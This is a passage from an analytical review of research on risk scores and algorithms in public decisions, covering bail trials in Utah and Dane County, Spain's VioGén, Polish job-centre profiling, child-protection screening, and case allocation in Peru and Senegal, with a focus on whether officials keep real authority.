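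Overall bail rates can also hide a score's influence on decisions. In Dane County, about 25% of defendants got cash bail whether or not the score was available. But when it was available, the share given cash bail fell from 15% to 11% among defendants for whom the tool recommended release, and rose from 43% to 52% among those for whom it recommended bail.

The tool's recommendations were more lenient than the judges in Utah and harsher than the judge in Dane County. In Utah, the tool recommended release for about two-thirds of defendants, while unaided judges released 18%. In Dane County, it recommended cash bail for about 36%, while the unaided judge set it for 25%. Since the formula is the same everywhere, the difference must come from the local tables, the defendants and the judges' habits.

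Judges kept most of the effective authority in Utah. Those who saw the PSA still set bail for 72% of the people it recommended releasing. This counts against the hypothesis that decision support shifts power to system designers, because a designer who made the Utah table more lenient would have added release recommendations, which judges mostly rejected.

### Outcomes that a court cannot observe

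It is harder to establish whether those overrides were mistakes. Releasing someone was a good decision if the person came back to court and stayed out of trouble, but a court learns this only about people it releases. If defendants stay in jail because they cannot pay bail, nobody learns what they would have done if released. Outcomes for defendants who pay bail do not show this either, because having money at stake may have changed their behaviour. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision being evaluated determines which outcomes researchers can observe.

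*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. When the software's decision would have differed from that of the company's officers, the company could tell which was right only if the officers had granted the loan, because a refused loan had no repayment record.

In the Utah cases where the tool would have recommended release but the judge did not see its recommendation, 9.8% of the people the judge released had a new arrest within two years, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. These raw figures are easy to misread. The difference could arise because the judges picked out the riskier people, or because time in jail made some people lose their jobs and made a new arrest more likely.

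In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) avoid part of the problem by judging each decision by what the defendant would do if released without bail, which gives four possible results.

| | Judge releases | Judge sets cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant would have no new arrest if released | Correct (cost 0) | Unnecessary bail (cost ℓ) |
| Defendant would have a new arrest if released | Release followed by arrest (cost 1) | Correct (cost 0) |

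The overall cost of a way of making decisions is

R = (share of releases followed by arrest) + ℓ × (share of unnecessary bail)

where both are shares of all cases, and ℓ is the cost of one unnecessary bail decision relative to one release followed by an arrest. If ℓ is 1, the two errors are equally bad and R is simply the error rate. Somebody who thinks it twice as bad to demand bail from a harmless person would set ℓ at 2. The data cannot supply this number, because it expresses a value judgement.

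The first comparison is between the judge alone and the judge with the score. Suppose a lottery divides 200 defendants into two groups of 100. Without the score, the judge releases 70 people, of whom 14 are arrested again and 56 are not. With the score, the judge releases 72, of whom 13 are arrested again and 59 are not. Nobody knows how many people in each group would have avoided a new arrest if everyone had been released, but that number, N, should be about the same in both groups because the lottery assigned them. The first group then has N − 56 unnecessary bail decisions and the second has N − 59. Whatever N is, the second group has three fewer unnecessary bail decisions and one fewer release followed by an arrest.

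This works only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. The assumption is safe in Utah, where defendants had no hearing at which to learn about the score. It is a little weaker in Dane County, where the lawyers on both sides also received the PSA and could have mentioned it to their clients.

No court let the PSA decide by itself, so how well it would perform alone is less certain. If the tool recommended release and the judge set bail, the relevant outcome is missing. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore work out a best case and a worst case for the tool. D'Amour shows that, using one group only, the gap between them is (1 + ℓ) times the share of cases with this missing outcome. If ℓ is 1, the gap is about 15 percentage points in the Dane County group with the score, where such cases made up 7.4% of the total, and about 92 points in the Utah group with the score,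 where they made up 46.1%. The method can therefore be useful for evaluating a tool that is harsher than the judge, but it reveals very little about one that is much more lenient.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County's Community Justice Council began looking into risk assessment partly because of concern about racial disparities. It agreed to a trial that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The commissioner, the judicial officer in charge of the hearing, received the PSA in a randomly selected half of first hearings.

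Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, and presented the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings. Giving the judge the PSA score did not significantly change how often decisions were wrong, as measured by new arrests, or the rate of either type of error (unnecessary bail or release followed by an arrest). Following the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did, with no clear difference in releases followed by an arrest.

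They then tried values of ℓ from 0.01 to 100. For new arrests, the data favour the judge over the PSA alone once ℓ reaches 1.78. The 2024 preprint gives thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent arrests. Below these thresholds the data are inconclusive, and they do not favour the PSA at any value tested.

The abstract says that replacing the judge with an algorithm "yields worse classification performance". For new arrests in general, this depends on ℓ, the relative weight given to the two errors. The result is inconclusive if they are equally bad or if an arrest after release is worse. The evidence is much stronger for violent arrests, probably because only 5% of defendants had one. If the aim is to prevent violence, nearly every decision to impose bail is unnecessary, and the tool recommended bail more often than the judge imposed it.

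Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for a better rule for when to show the judge the PSA. The best one would show it only if the violence flag was on and the other two scores were fairly high, and would cut the error rate by just one percentage point. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model now several generations old, and it too set more unnecessary bail than the judge. The model had none of the other information from the hearing, so this is a weak test of what newer models could do with a full file.

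In the final report on the whole trial, Danser and colleagues found moderate shifts in decisions, which were larger for some defendants than the averages suggest. Among people who scored 5 for a new arrest, commissioners released 45% without cash bail when they had the PSA and 58% when they didn't. Most of the difference was in people given bail of $500 or less instead. New arrests did not differ significantly (28% of defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other), and neither did violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness.

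Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, and call both a best guess. One is that the PSA did not predict well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail, those with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. But selective labels affect this comparison too. If commissioners kept the riskiest high scorers in jail, the high scorers who got out would be less risky than high scorers as a whole.

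The other explanation is that bail itself does little to change defendants' behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but behave if they had to pay it. Access to the PSA moved about 6% of decisions towards its recommendations. If 5% of the defendants in those cases respond to bail, the number who misbehave would change by about 0.3 per hundred defendants, even if every decision had moved in the same direction, and the trial was far too small to detect a change of that size.

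Ben-Michael and colleagues say a single judge made the decisions, with and without the PSA, although the final report refers to commissioners in the plural. Either way, an average from one county court cannot show whether some judges use a score well and others badly.

### Whether overrides help

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm. They relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. If a strict judge and a lenient one receive similar defendants, the behavior of those whom only the lenient judge would release gives some idea of what the strict judge's detainees would have done if released.

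Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than choosing at random which recommendations to reject. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The study has suggestive evidence that they were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. For example, a judge might reasonably depart from a score based on past missed court dates after learning at the hearing that the defendant's brother will drive him to court. Detaining this week's defendants because somebody released last week committed a notorious crime would be an overreaction.

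These findings seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the PSA alone did no better than the judge and produced more unnecessary bail, partly because the studies measure different things. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* measures the misconduct rate among released defendants. Comparing those rates is fair only if the judge and the algorithm release the same number of people, so it tests which is better at choosing whom to release. The Dane County analysis instead counts the errors the PSA would make with the county's own table, which recommended bail much more often than the judge set it.

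A tool can rank people well and still do badly on the second test. Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants would have a new arrest if released, and that a tool gives those 20 the highest scores. If the local table recommends bail for the top 36, there are 16 unnecessary bail decisions and no arrests after release. A judge who sets bail for 25 people, including 14 of the 20, makes 11 unnecessary bail decisions, and there are 6 arrests after release. The judge is worse at ranking. But if ℓ is 2, so that an unnecessary bail decision counts twice as much as an arrest after release, the weighted errors total 32 for the tool and 28 for the judge. Fixing this would require a different table, not a different tool.

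The two sets of results also agree in one respect, because Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that the Dane County judge was especially good at choosing which PSA recommendations to reject, either when the PSA recommended bail or when it recommended release. That judge may also have been one of the better ones. Both studies measure decisions against misconduct, although a judge can have lawful reasons for leniency other than a low risk of misconduct.

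### Earlier reforms in Virginia and Kentucky

Virginia's experience suggests that some of judges' apparent errors come from considerations that a risk score leaves out. The state introduced risk scores in felony sentencing, rather than bail, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison without endangering the public. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2022) found that judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were more lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend, because courts have long regarded the young as less to blame. This leniency is a mistake if judged only by predicted reoffending, but it follows a sentencing principle that the score did not include. Judges also appeared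 to use the scores less over time.

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions and favoured release without cash bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Reformers expected the law to reduce jail populations without harming public safety. Using data from more than a million criminal cases, Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that bail decisions changed significantly but releases rose only a little, and that missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. The changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits.

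A recommendation can affect judges' decisions even if they learn nothing from it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright considers this consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For instance, a judge may be blamed less if a released defendant commits a crime when the tool had recommended release. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) formally model the same idea, treating the recommendation as a default that has a downside for the decision-maker to depart from. Their example is the opposite case, a judge who is reluctant to overrule a high-risk assessment.

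If judges follow the tool because they expect objections when they override it, that could help explain why the effects in Kentucky faded. Judges who found that nobody objected would have had less reason to follow it. Boredom with the scores or distrust of them would also explain the fading, and the evidence does not show which explanation is right. Effects also faded in the county where child protection teams saw scores only in the morning, so early results from any of these tools may overstate their lasting influence.

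### Predicted risk and the benefit of bail

The PSA predicts what a defendant will do if released, but Imai and colleagues argue that a judge also needs to know what difference bail would make. They sort defendants into four types. "Safe" defendants would have no new arrest whether or not the judge set bail, and "hopeless" ones would have one either way. "Preventable" defendants would have a new arrest only if the judge did not set bail, and "backlash" defendants only if the judge did. A risk score cannot distinguish preventable defendants from hopeless ones, because both would have a new arrest if released.

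In the simplest version of their argument, p₀ is the chance of a new arrest if the judge releases the defendant, p₁ is the chance if the judge sets bail, and c is the cost of bail relative to the cost of one new arrest. Bail is then worthwhile if

p₀ − p₁ > c

A rule based on the risk score alone replaces this with p₀ > c, which amounts to assuming that bail always prevents a new arrest. Suppose a defendant has a 40% chance of a new arrest if released, and c is 0.2. The rule recommends bail regardless of how much bail would reduce that chance. If bail would cut it to 10%, the recommendation is right, because the benefit of 0.3 exceeds c. If bail would cut it only to 35%, the benefit is 0.05, and the judge should release the defendant.

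Imai and colleagues use the term "triage score" for a tool that predicts outcomes under each possible decision. Their framework also allows for regret, such as an extra penalty for demanding bail from someone who would have behaved without it. With only two possible decisions, regret can be rewritten as ordinary losses, so the main practical change is that the calculation includes p₁.

The framework was applied to the Utah trial under many assumptions about costs. The higher the cost assigned to bail, the wider the range of assumptions under which decisions made with the PSA were better than those made without it. This is expected, since judges without the PSA set bail more often. Under many other combinations of assumptions, it was unclear which decisions were better. Counting rearrest after bail as a cost could also change the best policy substantially. In one comparison of missed court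 dates, the best policy used much less cash bail than the risk-score approach recommended at the same assumed cost of bail.

These estimates need a stronger assumption than the Dane County comparison of the judge with and without the score. To estimate what would have happened under the other decision, researchers must have data on everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome. That assumption is plausible in Utah because the researchers obtained the files the judges worked from, including the officers' written statements. It would be much less plausible in a courtroom where the judge can see the defendant and hear from the lawyers.

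Nobody has yet built a triage score for bail, and Imai and colleagues do not explain how to build one. A court that wanted one would have to put a figure on c, which is missing from the local tables. Much could depend on that figure. If bail keeps only about one defendant in twenty from misbehaving, as the Dane County estimate suggests, then demanding it from a typical defendant is worthwhile only when it does less than a twentieth as much harm as the misconduct it is meant to prevent.

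## Whether a human final say keeps authority with the official

Agencies usually defend decision-support systems by arguing that authority stays with officials, because the system only advises and an official makes the final decision. For example, the *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), a manual from Spain's Interior Ministry, describes police risk assessment as an estimate meant to help the professional decide.

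EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives agencies a legal reason to keep a person in the process. European regulators have warned that an agency cannot avoid the restriction by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". But they have not fully defined what counts as meaningful involvement, according to *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025).

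A human final say leaves formal authority with the official. The official also keeps effective authority only if he or she is allowed to depart from the system's output, has time to examine the case, has some independent information, can notice when the output is wrong, and is not penalized for departing from it.

All five conditions have to hold in the same case. Suppose a caseworker may always override but has time to read only half the files. Of the files she reads that have a wrong recommendation, 80% contain a fact that would expose the error. She spots that fact half the time, and when she does, she overrides the recommendation 75% of the time. She will then correct 15% of the wrong recommendations (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75), even though each step succeeds at least half the time and her agency can truthfully say that she has the final say in every case.

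### Permission to depart: VioGén in Spain

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to estimate the risk that a man reported for abusing his current or former partner will attack her again. By January 2025, police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments covering over 831,500 women, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

When a woman reports abuse, an officer marks each of 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". Each level comes with set police measures, according to Ministerio de Igualdad's *Atención policial*. The police must also review the case within 72 hours at the extreme level and every 60 days at the low one.

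Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers using the version introduced in 2019 could raise the risk level but not lower it. Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, had no access to the code or the ministry's data. The audit also cites a 2014 study in which officers left the level unchanged in 95% of cases. Officials still gave a figure of about 95% a decade later, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star. A new version, VioGén-2, took effect on 30 June 2025, so these figures describe earlier versions.

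Under the raise-only rule, an officer who thinks a woman is in more danger than the software calculated can act on that view, but one who thinks she is in less danger cannot. The final-say argument requires that officers be able to act on either view. The rule is defensible, because failing to protect a woman who is later killed is far worse than sending a needless patrol. But it means that the people who designed the formula set the minimum level of protection in every case.

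Practice has not always matched the rule. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a September 2020 court ruling against the Interior Ministry in the case of a woman who had reported her husband to the Civil Guard and asked for a protection order. The software rated her risk as low, but the officers recorded the lowest level instead, without making further inquiries. The court held the ministry responsible for protecting her inadequately. The events may predate the raise-only rule, but the officers did exercise a final say, and they used it to lower a rating that was already low.

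Eticas infers from the 95% figure that officers consider the level more than a recommendation and are delegating their agency to the system. The figure alone cannot establish this, because measuring the level's influence requires comparable cases in which officers could not see it, as in the bail trials.

The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the police had assessed with VioGén, and found that 55 of the women had been rated negligible or low risk. That is 56%, compared with about 87% of all active cases in 2021, by Eticas's figures. The women who were killed therefore tended to have higher ratings than most, so the ratings did contain some information. Officers could have raised the level in any of the 55 cases, but that power is of little use if they cannot tell which cases need it, and about 60,000 active cases had these ratings at the end of 2021 alone.

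### Time and penalties: profiling in Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles" by their supposed employment potential. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. People in the third, about a third of the unemployed, could get almost no help in practice. Counsellors could change the profile that the software assigned, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once. But they changed only 0.58% of all profiles. Later counts put the share of profiles changed higher, though still below 4%.

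Changing a profile took more effort than accepting it, because the counsellor had to type a justification. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded all such changes, and the ministry could inspect the records. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Neither account gives an example of a supervisor punishing a counsellor. Fear alone may have discouraged changes, because counsellors did not have to explain accepting a wrong profile.

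Counsellors also had little time for each case. In 2014 there was an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and the reform added new duties without adding staff. The software filled in eight of the 24 questions from existing records, and the counsellor answered the other 16 during an interview. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of those 16 questions. The following year, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Few counsellors could have formed a separate view of somebody's prospects in that time, even if overriding the software had been easy.

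Although counsellors rarely overrode the software, they had considerable influence over the answers that went into it. To record what made it difficult for a person to take up work, they had to choose from 22 options, none of which was homelessness. Some counsellors recorded a homeless person's difficulty as "too much competition" or as a lack of job-seeking skills. Others made sure the person ended up in the third profile regardless of the score. Many questions were also so vague that the result depended on how the counsellor explained them, or whether the counsellor asked them at all.

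Counsellors therefore kept some effective authority, but they exercised it while entering data, before the final decision on which the final-say argument rests, so the override statistics did not capture it. The unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no right of appeal against the profile. This is a poor form of discretion because neither the ministry nor the person affected could check it. Spanish officers may have similar discretion when they mark VioGén's indicators as present or absent, and the 95% figure would not capture that either.

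Research on why officials follow automated advice has mostly focused on human psychology. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, argues that policy, organisation, professional norms and the technology itself also affect whether frontline staff can oversee a system. The Polish evidence fits this view. Counsellors did not need to trust the software to accept its results, and in a government evaluation 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified in law what data the system used, and the government then agreed to abolish the system by December 2019.

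### Independent information: the Douglas County transcripts

Child protection teams in Douglas County, Colorado, worked under much better conditions. Wildeman and three colleagues obtained recordings of 41 meetings at which these teams discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. A lottery determined which teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20. Teams with access reviewed the family's history, then read and discussed the new report before opening the score. They spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report, more than twice the length of a Polish profiling interview.

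The caseworkers focused on very high and very low scores. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant, and another described mid-range scores as useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score whom the agency was likely to remove from home. This could have helped the caseworkers interpret a 12, but nobody discussed it. The team had to decide whether to investigate, and the agency had not told them what score should tip the decision toward investigating.

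When a score conflicted with their view, caseworkers usually explained the difference and kept their decision. They often had good reason to. The model did not use the new report, so it could not take account of a child's new injury or a parent's recent relapse. Caseworkers also knew which reporters tended to be reliable, who actually lived with the child, and whether a social worker was already visiting. In one case they suggested that a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight.

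The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score, and both times the score prompted people to reconsider evidence they already had. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the agency already had an open case on the child. A score of 20 made one caseworker uncomfortable with this, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case.

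Two changes are few, but the rate is higher than 2 in 207 because some of the 207 reports went to teams that could not see a score. The researchers also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but their estimate is imprecise. A score ten points higher could have multiplied the odds of an investigation by between about 0.4 and 1.8, so a modest influence is possible. The recordings date from soon after the county introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were watching.

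On this evidence, authority stayed with the caseworkers, mainly because they formed a view from their own information before seeing the score. The evidence does not show that they were right to disregard the score. They knew little about how the tool worked, and some had not read the training materials. Several expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the model did not use criminal records. The researchers never saw them question a score that agreed with their decision.

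### Noticing errors: the Allegheny scoring fault

Officials can usually tell that they disagree with a score, but not whether the score is wrong. A fault in Allegheny County's screening tool made it possible to study disagreement and error separately. The software miscalculated some of its inputs, so hotline staff sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores staff saw with those the model should have produced.

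Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where the county required a supervisor's approval to depart from the recommendation. This is some of the best evidence that officials can catch errors in practice, because the cases were real and nobody had planned the fault as a test.

The staff may not have recognised any of these scores as faulty. They could read the family's records themselves, and a correct score summarises much the same records. Somebody who decided mainly from the file would therefore agree more often with correct scores than with distorted ones. In that case, access to the records protected families from the error more than any skill in judging the software did.

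This also limits what the Allegheny result shows about other errors. If a record is wrong, it may mislead both the official and the software. A score can also be wrong without looking odd. If high scores for poor families reflect an agency's habit of removing their children too readily, they will match what experienced staff expect. Similarly, an official who reads only a summary written by the system, as can happen in UK asylum cases, cannot see which facts it omits.

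### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available information suggests it is wrong, would make an official too passive. An official who shows selective adherence would still exercise judgment but apply it unequally, following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the affected person's group.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for both in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, which reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants had to decide which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They received a prediction of each teacher's performance and other information that conflicted with it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people defer more to machines than to human experts, the first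 group should have followed the prediction more often.

It did not in either the first experiment, with 605 participants, or the second, with 904. The second experiment also varied whether the teacher with the poor prediction appeared to belong to an ethnic minority. Participants were more likely to follow the prediction when it fitted the stereotype, and there was no significant difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from an expert.

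The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants and again found no automation bias, but this time it found no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from minority backgrounds, of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also have differed from the earlier participants before the scandal, and the design cannot separate the two explanations.

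The experiments compare deference to an algorithm with deference to an expert, so they do not show that people follow either one to the right degree. The participants also had no queue of cases and no supervisor checking their overrides, whereas counsellors in Poland had practical reasons to go along with the software. The absence of automation bias in the experiments is therefore compatible with the counsellors' near-total acceptance of the software's profiles.

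Selective adherence would be a problem even in an agency where officials often override the tool they use. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 100 people from each of two groups, and officials override 40 of the flags in the first group but only 20 in the second. The tool treated the groups equally, but 60 people in the first group and 80 in the second face an unjustified investigation. An auditor who examined only the software would find no difference between the groups, and one who looked only at the overall override rate would see only that officials corrected 30% of the errors.

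### Whether oversight rules can make matters worse

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known case against relying on a human final say. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that these policies rest on the untested assumption that people can do the overseeing, and that most of the evidence is against it. He concludes that the policies therefore legitimise tools that governments should not be using. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty tool by pointing to the official who makes the decision. If something goes wrong, the official can take the blame, even though managers and vendors chose the tool.

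A 2015 Spanish law requires oversight arrangements, including auditing, for automated administrative action, but only where no human takes part. Eticas objects that this leaves out VioGén, although officers accept nearly all of its ratings. An officer's involvement therefore relieves the ministry of a duty to have the system checked, whether or not the officer reviews its ratings. The EU's AI Act may not fill this gap. Martínez Garay (2025) argues in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* that VioGén falls outside the Act's definition of AI because its formula does not adapt after deployment.

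Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the tool. He does not propose removing the official. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* proposes that agencies also keep testing how effective human control is after a system goes live, and warns that untested oversight could even worsen the effects on the people concerned.

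The main reply is that human discretion has sometimes helped. Allegheny's staff departed more often from distorted scores than from others. Grimon and Mills estimate that, in the Colorado trial, teams that could see the score but were free to disregard it did at least as well as a rule based on the score alone. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the gap between Allegheny's investigation rates for Black and white children was 9% with workers' decisions, and would have been 20% if the tool had decided alone. The smaller gap is hard to reconcile with workers simply deferring to the tool, but it does not prove that they made better decisions, because the study could not establish which children needed an investigation.

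These cases are good evidence against the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but much weaker evidence against Green's proposal. All of them come from child protection screening, where staff had access to family records and a report that the model had not used. Bail judges also had information of their own, yet Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. If oversight works in one office and fails in another, it is reasonable to ask an agency for evidence that its own will work.

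### When the final say is more than a signature

Officials had at least some permission to override in all of these cases, so that permission is the least useful guide to who has effective authority. The order of work seems to matter more. Douglas County's caseworkers reached a view before they opened the score, so they had something to compare it with. A Polish counsellor spent the interview filling in the software's questionnaire, and the software produced the first overall assessment of the person.

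Separate access to the underlying records also matters. It probably allowed Allegheny's staff to resist faulty scores, but officials need time to read the records. An official with a few minutes per case and no source except the system's output can do little more than sign off on it, even if the law clearly says the decision is theirs.

An agency can require some extra work from officials who disagree with a system. Allegheny's staff departed from wrong scores even when they had to ask a supervisor, and a written reason can help a court or an affected person understand a decision. Polish counsellors faced extra work if they rejected a profile, along with heavy caseloads and fear of later criticism, but could accept any profile without giving a reason. An agency that wanted considered decisions could ask for a brief reason in a random sample of cases, including those where the official agreed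 with the system.

Officials who keep authority can still use it badly, as the Spanish officers did when they lowered a woman's risk level. An agency that relies on officials' final say as a safeguard therefore needs to know how many of the system's errors they correct and how many new ones they introduce, which an override rate does not measure.

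## Who chooses the cases: managers, audit units and central offices

Allocation authority is the power to decide which cases reach an official. Agencies exercise it when they select tax returns to audit, pick benefit claims for review, or give a difficult file to one lawyer rather than another. An official may lack this power even if she makes the final decision in every case she receives.

Authority over which cases get examined can move even when the same person still decides each case. Suppose a hypothetical city has 1,000 restaurants and one inspector, who can visit 50 a year and fines every dirty kitchen she finds. Her manager used to pick the 50 from customers' complaints, which mostly concerned busy restaurants in the centre. A new model now picks them from past violations, and most of its choices are in two poorer districts. The inspector still decides each fine by the same rules,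 but owners in the two districts now pay most of the fines and owners in the centre pay hardly any.

The power to choose cases is also harder to check than a decision about a case. An official can override a recommendation only in a case that somebody has opened. If the model doesn't select a filthy restaurant for inspection, there is no file, no signature and nothing to appeal, so override rates don't measure that error.

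### Managers and an algorithm in Peru

A field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, suggests that the choice of who handles a case affects how much work gets done. When OEFA's inspectors report a suspected violation, legal analysts bring charges, consider the company's reply and propose a fine. If they take more than nine months, or twelve with an extension, the agency has to drop the case. Team leaders had traditionally decided which analyst got which case. In 2023 the agency had a large backlog and was hiring dozens of temporary analysts, so it built an algorithm to assign the cases instead.

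The algorithm sorted cases by economic sector, gave priority to those close to a legal deadline, shuffled them at random and dealt them out as evenly as possible among the sector's analysts. It then worked out which cases each analyst should take on in the time available. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after the task of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size:

maximise Σ vᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢxᵢ ≤ T and Σ xᵢ ≤ N

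where xᵢ is 1 if the analyst should work on case i and 0 if not, vᵢ is the importance or urgency of the case, tᵢ is the time it should take, T is the analyst's total time, and N is a cap on the number of cases. The program also gave each case a suggested completion date. It repeated the whole procedure for 100 different shuffles, and the agency used the one that would finish the most cases by the end of the year, at least on paper.

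Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, compared this algorithm with the managers it replaced. Their sample contains 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. A lottery gave 56 analysts the algorithm's lists, which held 833 cases. The algorithm had also drawn up lists for the other 39 analysts, but the agency erased those lists and asked managers to distribute the same 572 cases among these analysts as they saw fit. Managers could therefore do better only by matching cases to analysts more skilfully, not by picking easier cases. A separate lottery determined which cases displayed the suggested dates.

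By the end of 2023, analysts had finished 40.4% of all cases in the sample, including 44.1% of those assigned by managers and 37.8% of those assigned by the algorithm. After adjustment for the sector, the case and the analyst, the algorithm lowered timely completion by 5.0 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 10 points to no effect, and a test based on reshuffling the lottery gave a p-value of 0.07. Adjusting only for sector gives a much less precise estimate, a reduction of 4.3 points. This is moderate evidence of harm. Ferreira and Cermeño León had preregistered the opposite prediction, so they are unlikely to have gone looking for this result.

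Showing a suggested date, by contrast, raised timely completion by about 4 points, again significant only at the 10% level. The gain was 5.3 points among cases that managers had assigned and 0.5 points among those on the algorithm's lists. Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that the dates work best alongside managers' judgement, but the gap between the two figures is well within the margin of error. Analysts may also have put dated cases ahead of undated ones on the same list, which would increase the measured effect without increasing the agency's output.

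Neither change had a detectable effect on fines or on how often companies appealed. Those comparisons mostly cover cases analysts had finished, so they cannot show what would have happened in the rest.

### What the managers knew

The managers seem to have done better because they gave hard cases to experienced analysts, who could handle them. When managers assigned the cases, those on experienced analysts' lists were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than those on less experienced analysts' lists. When the algorithm assigned them, the difference was only 3 points, which could be due to chance. The algorithm was designed to equalise workloads, so it gave complex cases to new and experienced analysts alike.

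The evidence that this caused the lost output is weaker. In one regression, the algorithm lowered timely completion by 9.5 points for complex cases and by less than 1 point for the others. However, the difference is significant only at the 10% level, and it is smaller and not significant in a second version with slightly different controls.

Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the managers' success to knowledge missing from the agency's data. Team leaders knew from daily contact who wrote well, who understood a sector's case law and who was reliable under pressure. This is plausible, but the trial does not show that software could never use such knowledge. The researchers measured experience from the agency's personnel records, which a better algorithm could also have used. The agency could not have done this for every analyst, because it ran the program in June, before hiring 34 of them.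 Part of the failure therefore came from this system's design and timing.

Two features of the trial may have biased the results in the managers' favour. The managers had fewer analysts to assign than usual, so they had more time to think about each one. The agency also cancelled nine analysts' lists before the work began, seven of them in the managers' group, although the remaining groups looked similar on the characteristics the researchers could measure.

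The analysts kept the same legal tasks throughout the trial. Their team leaders lost authority to the officials who, with help from an outside consultant, set the expected processing times and the value of each case. This fits the hypothesis that decision support moves power towards system designers. It also shows a drawback of that move, because the designers knew less about the staff than the managers did. The trial did not test letting a manager change a list proposed by the algorithm.

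### Tax inspectors and a risk score in Senegal

In Peru, both groups worked from the same pool of cases. An experiment in Senegal tested the other part of allocation authority, the choice of which cases to examine. Tax inspectors selected half of the country's annual audit programme, as they had in the past, while a transparent risk-scoring algorithm selected the other half (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*).

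Audits that the algorithm selected were 17 percentage points less likely to take place. They detected 47% less evasion, gave worse value for money and did not reduce corruption. Bachas and colleagues estimate that replacing the risk score with a more complex machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They attribute the results to inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data.

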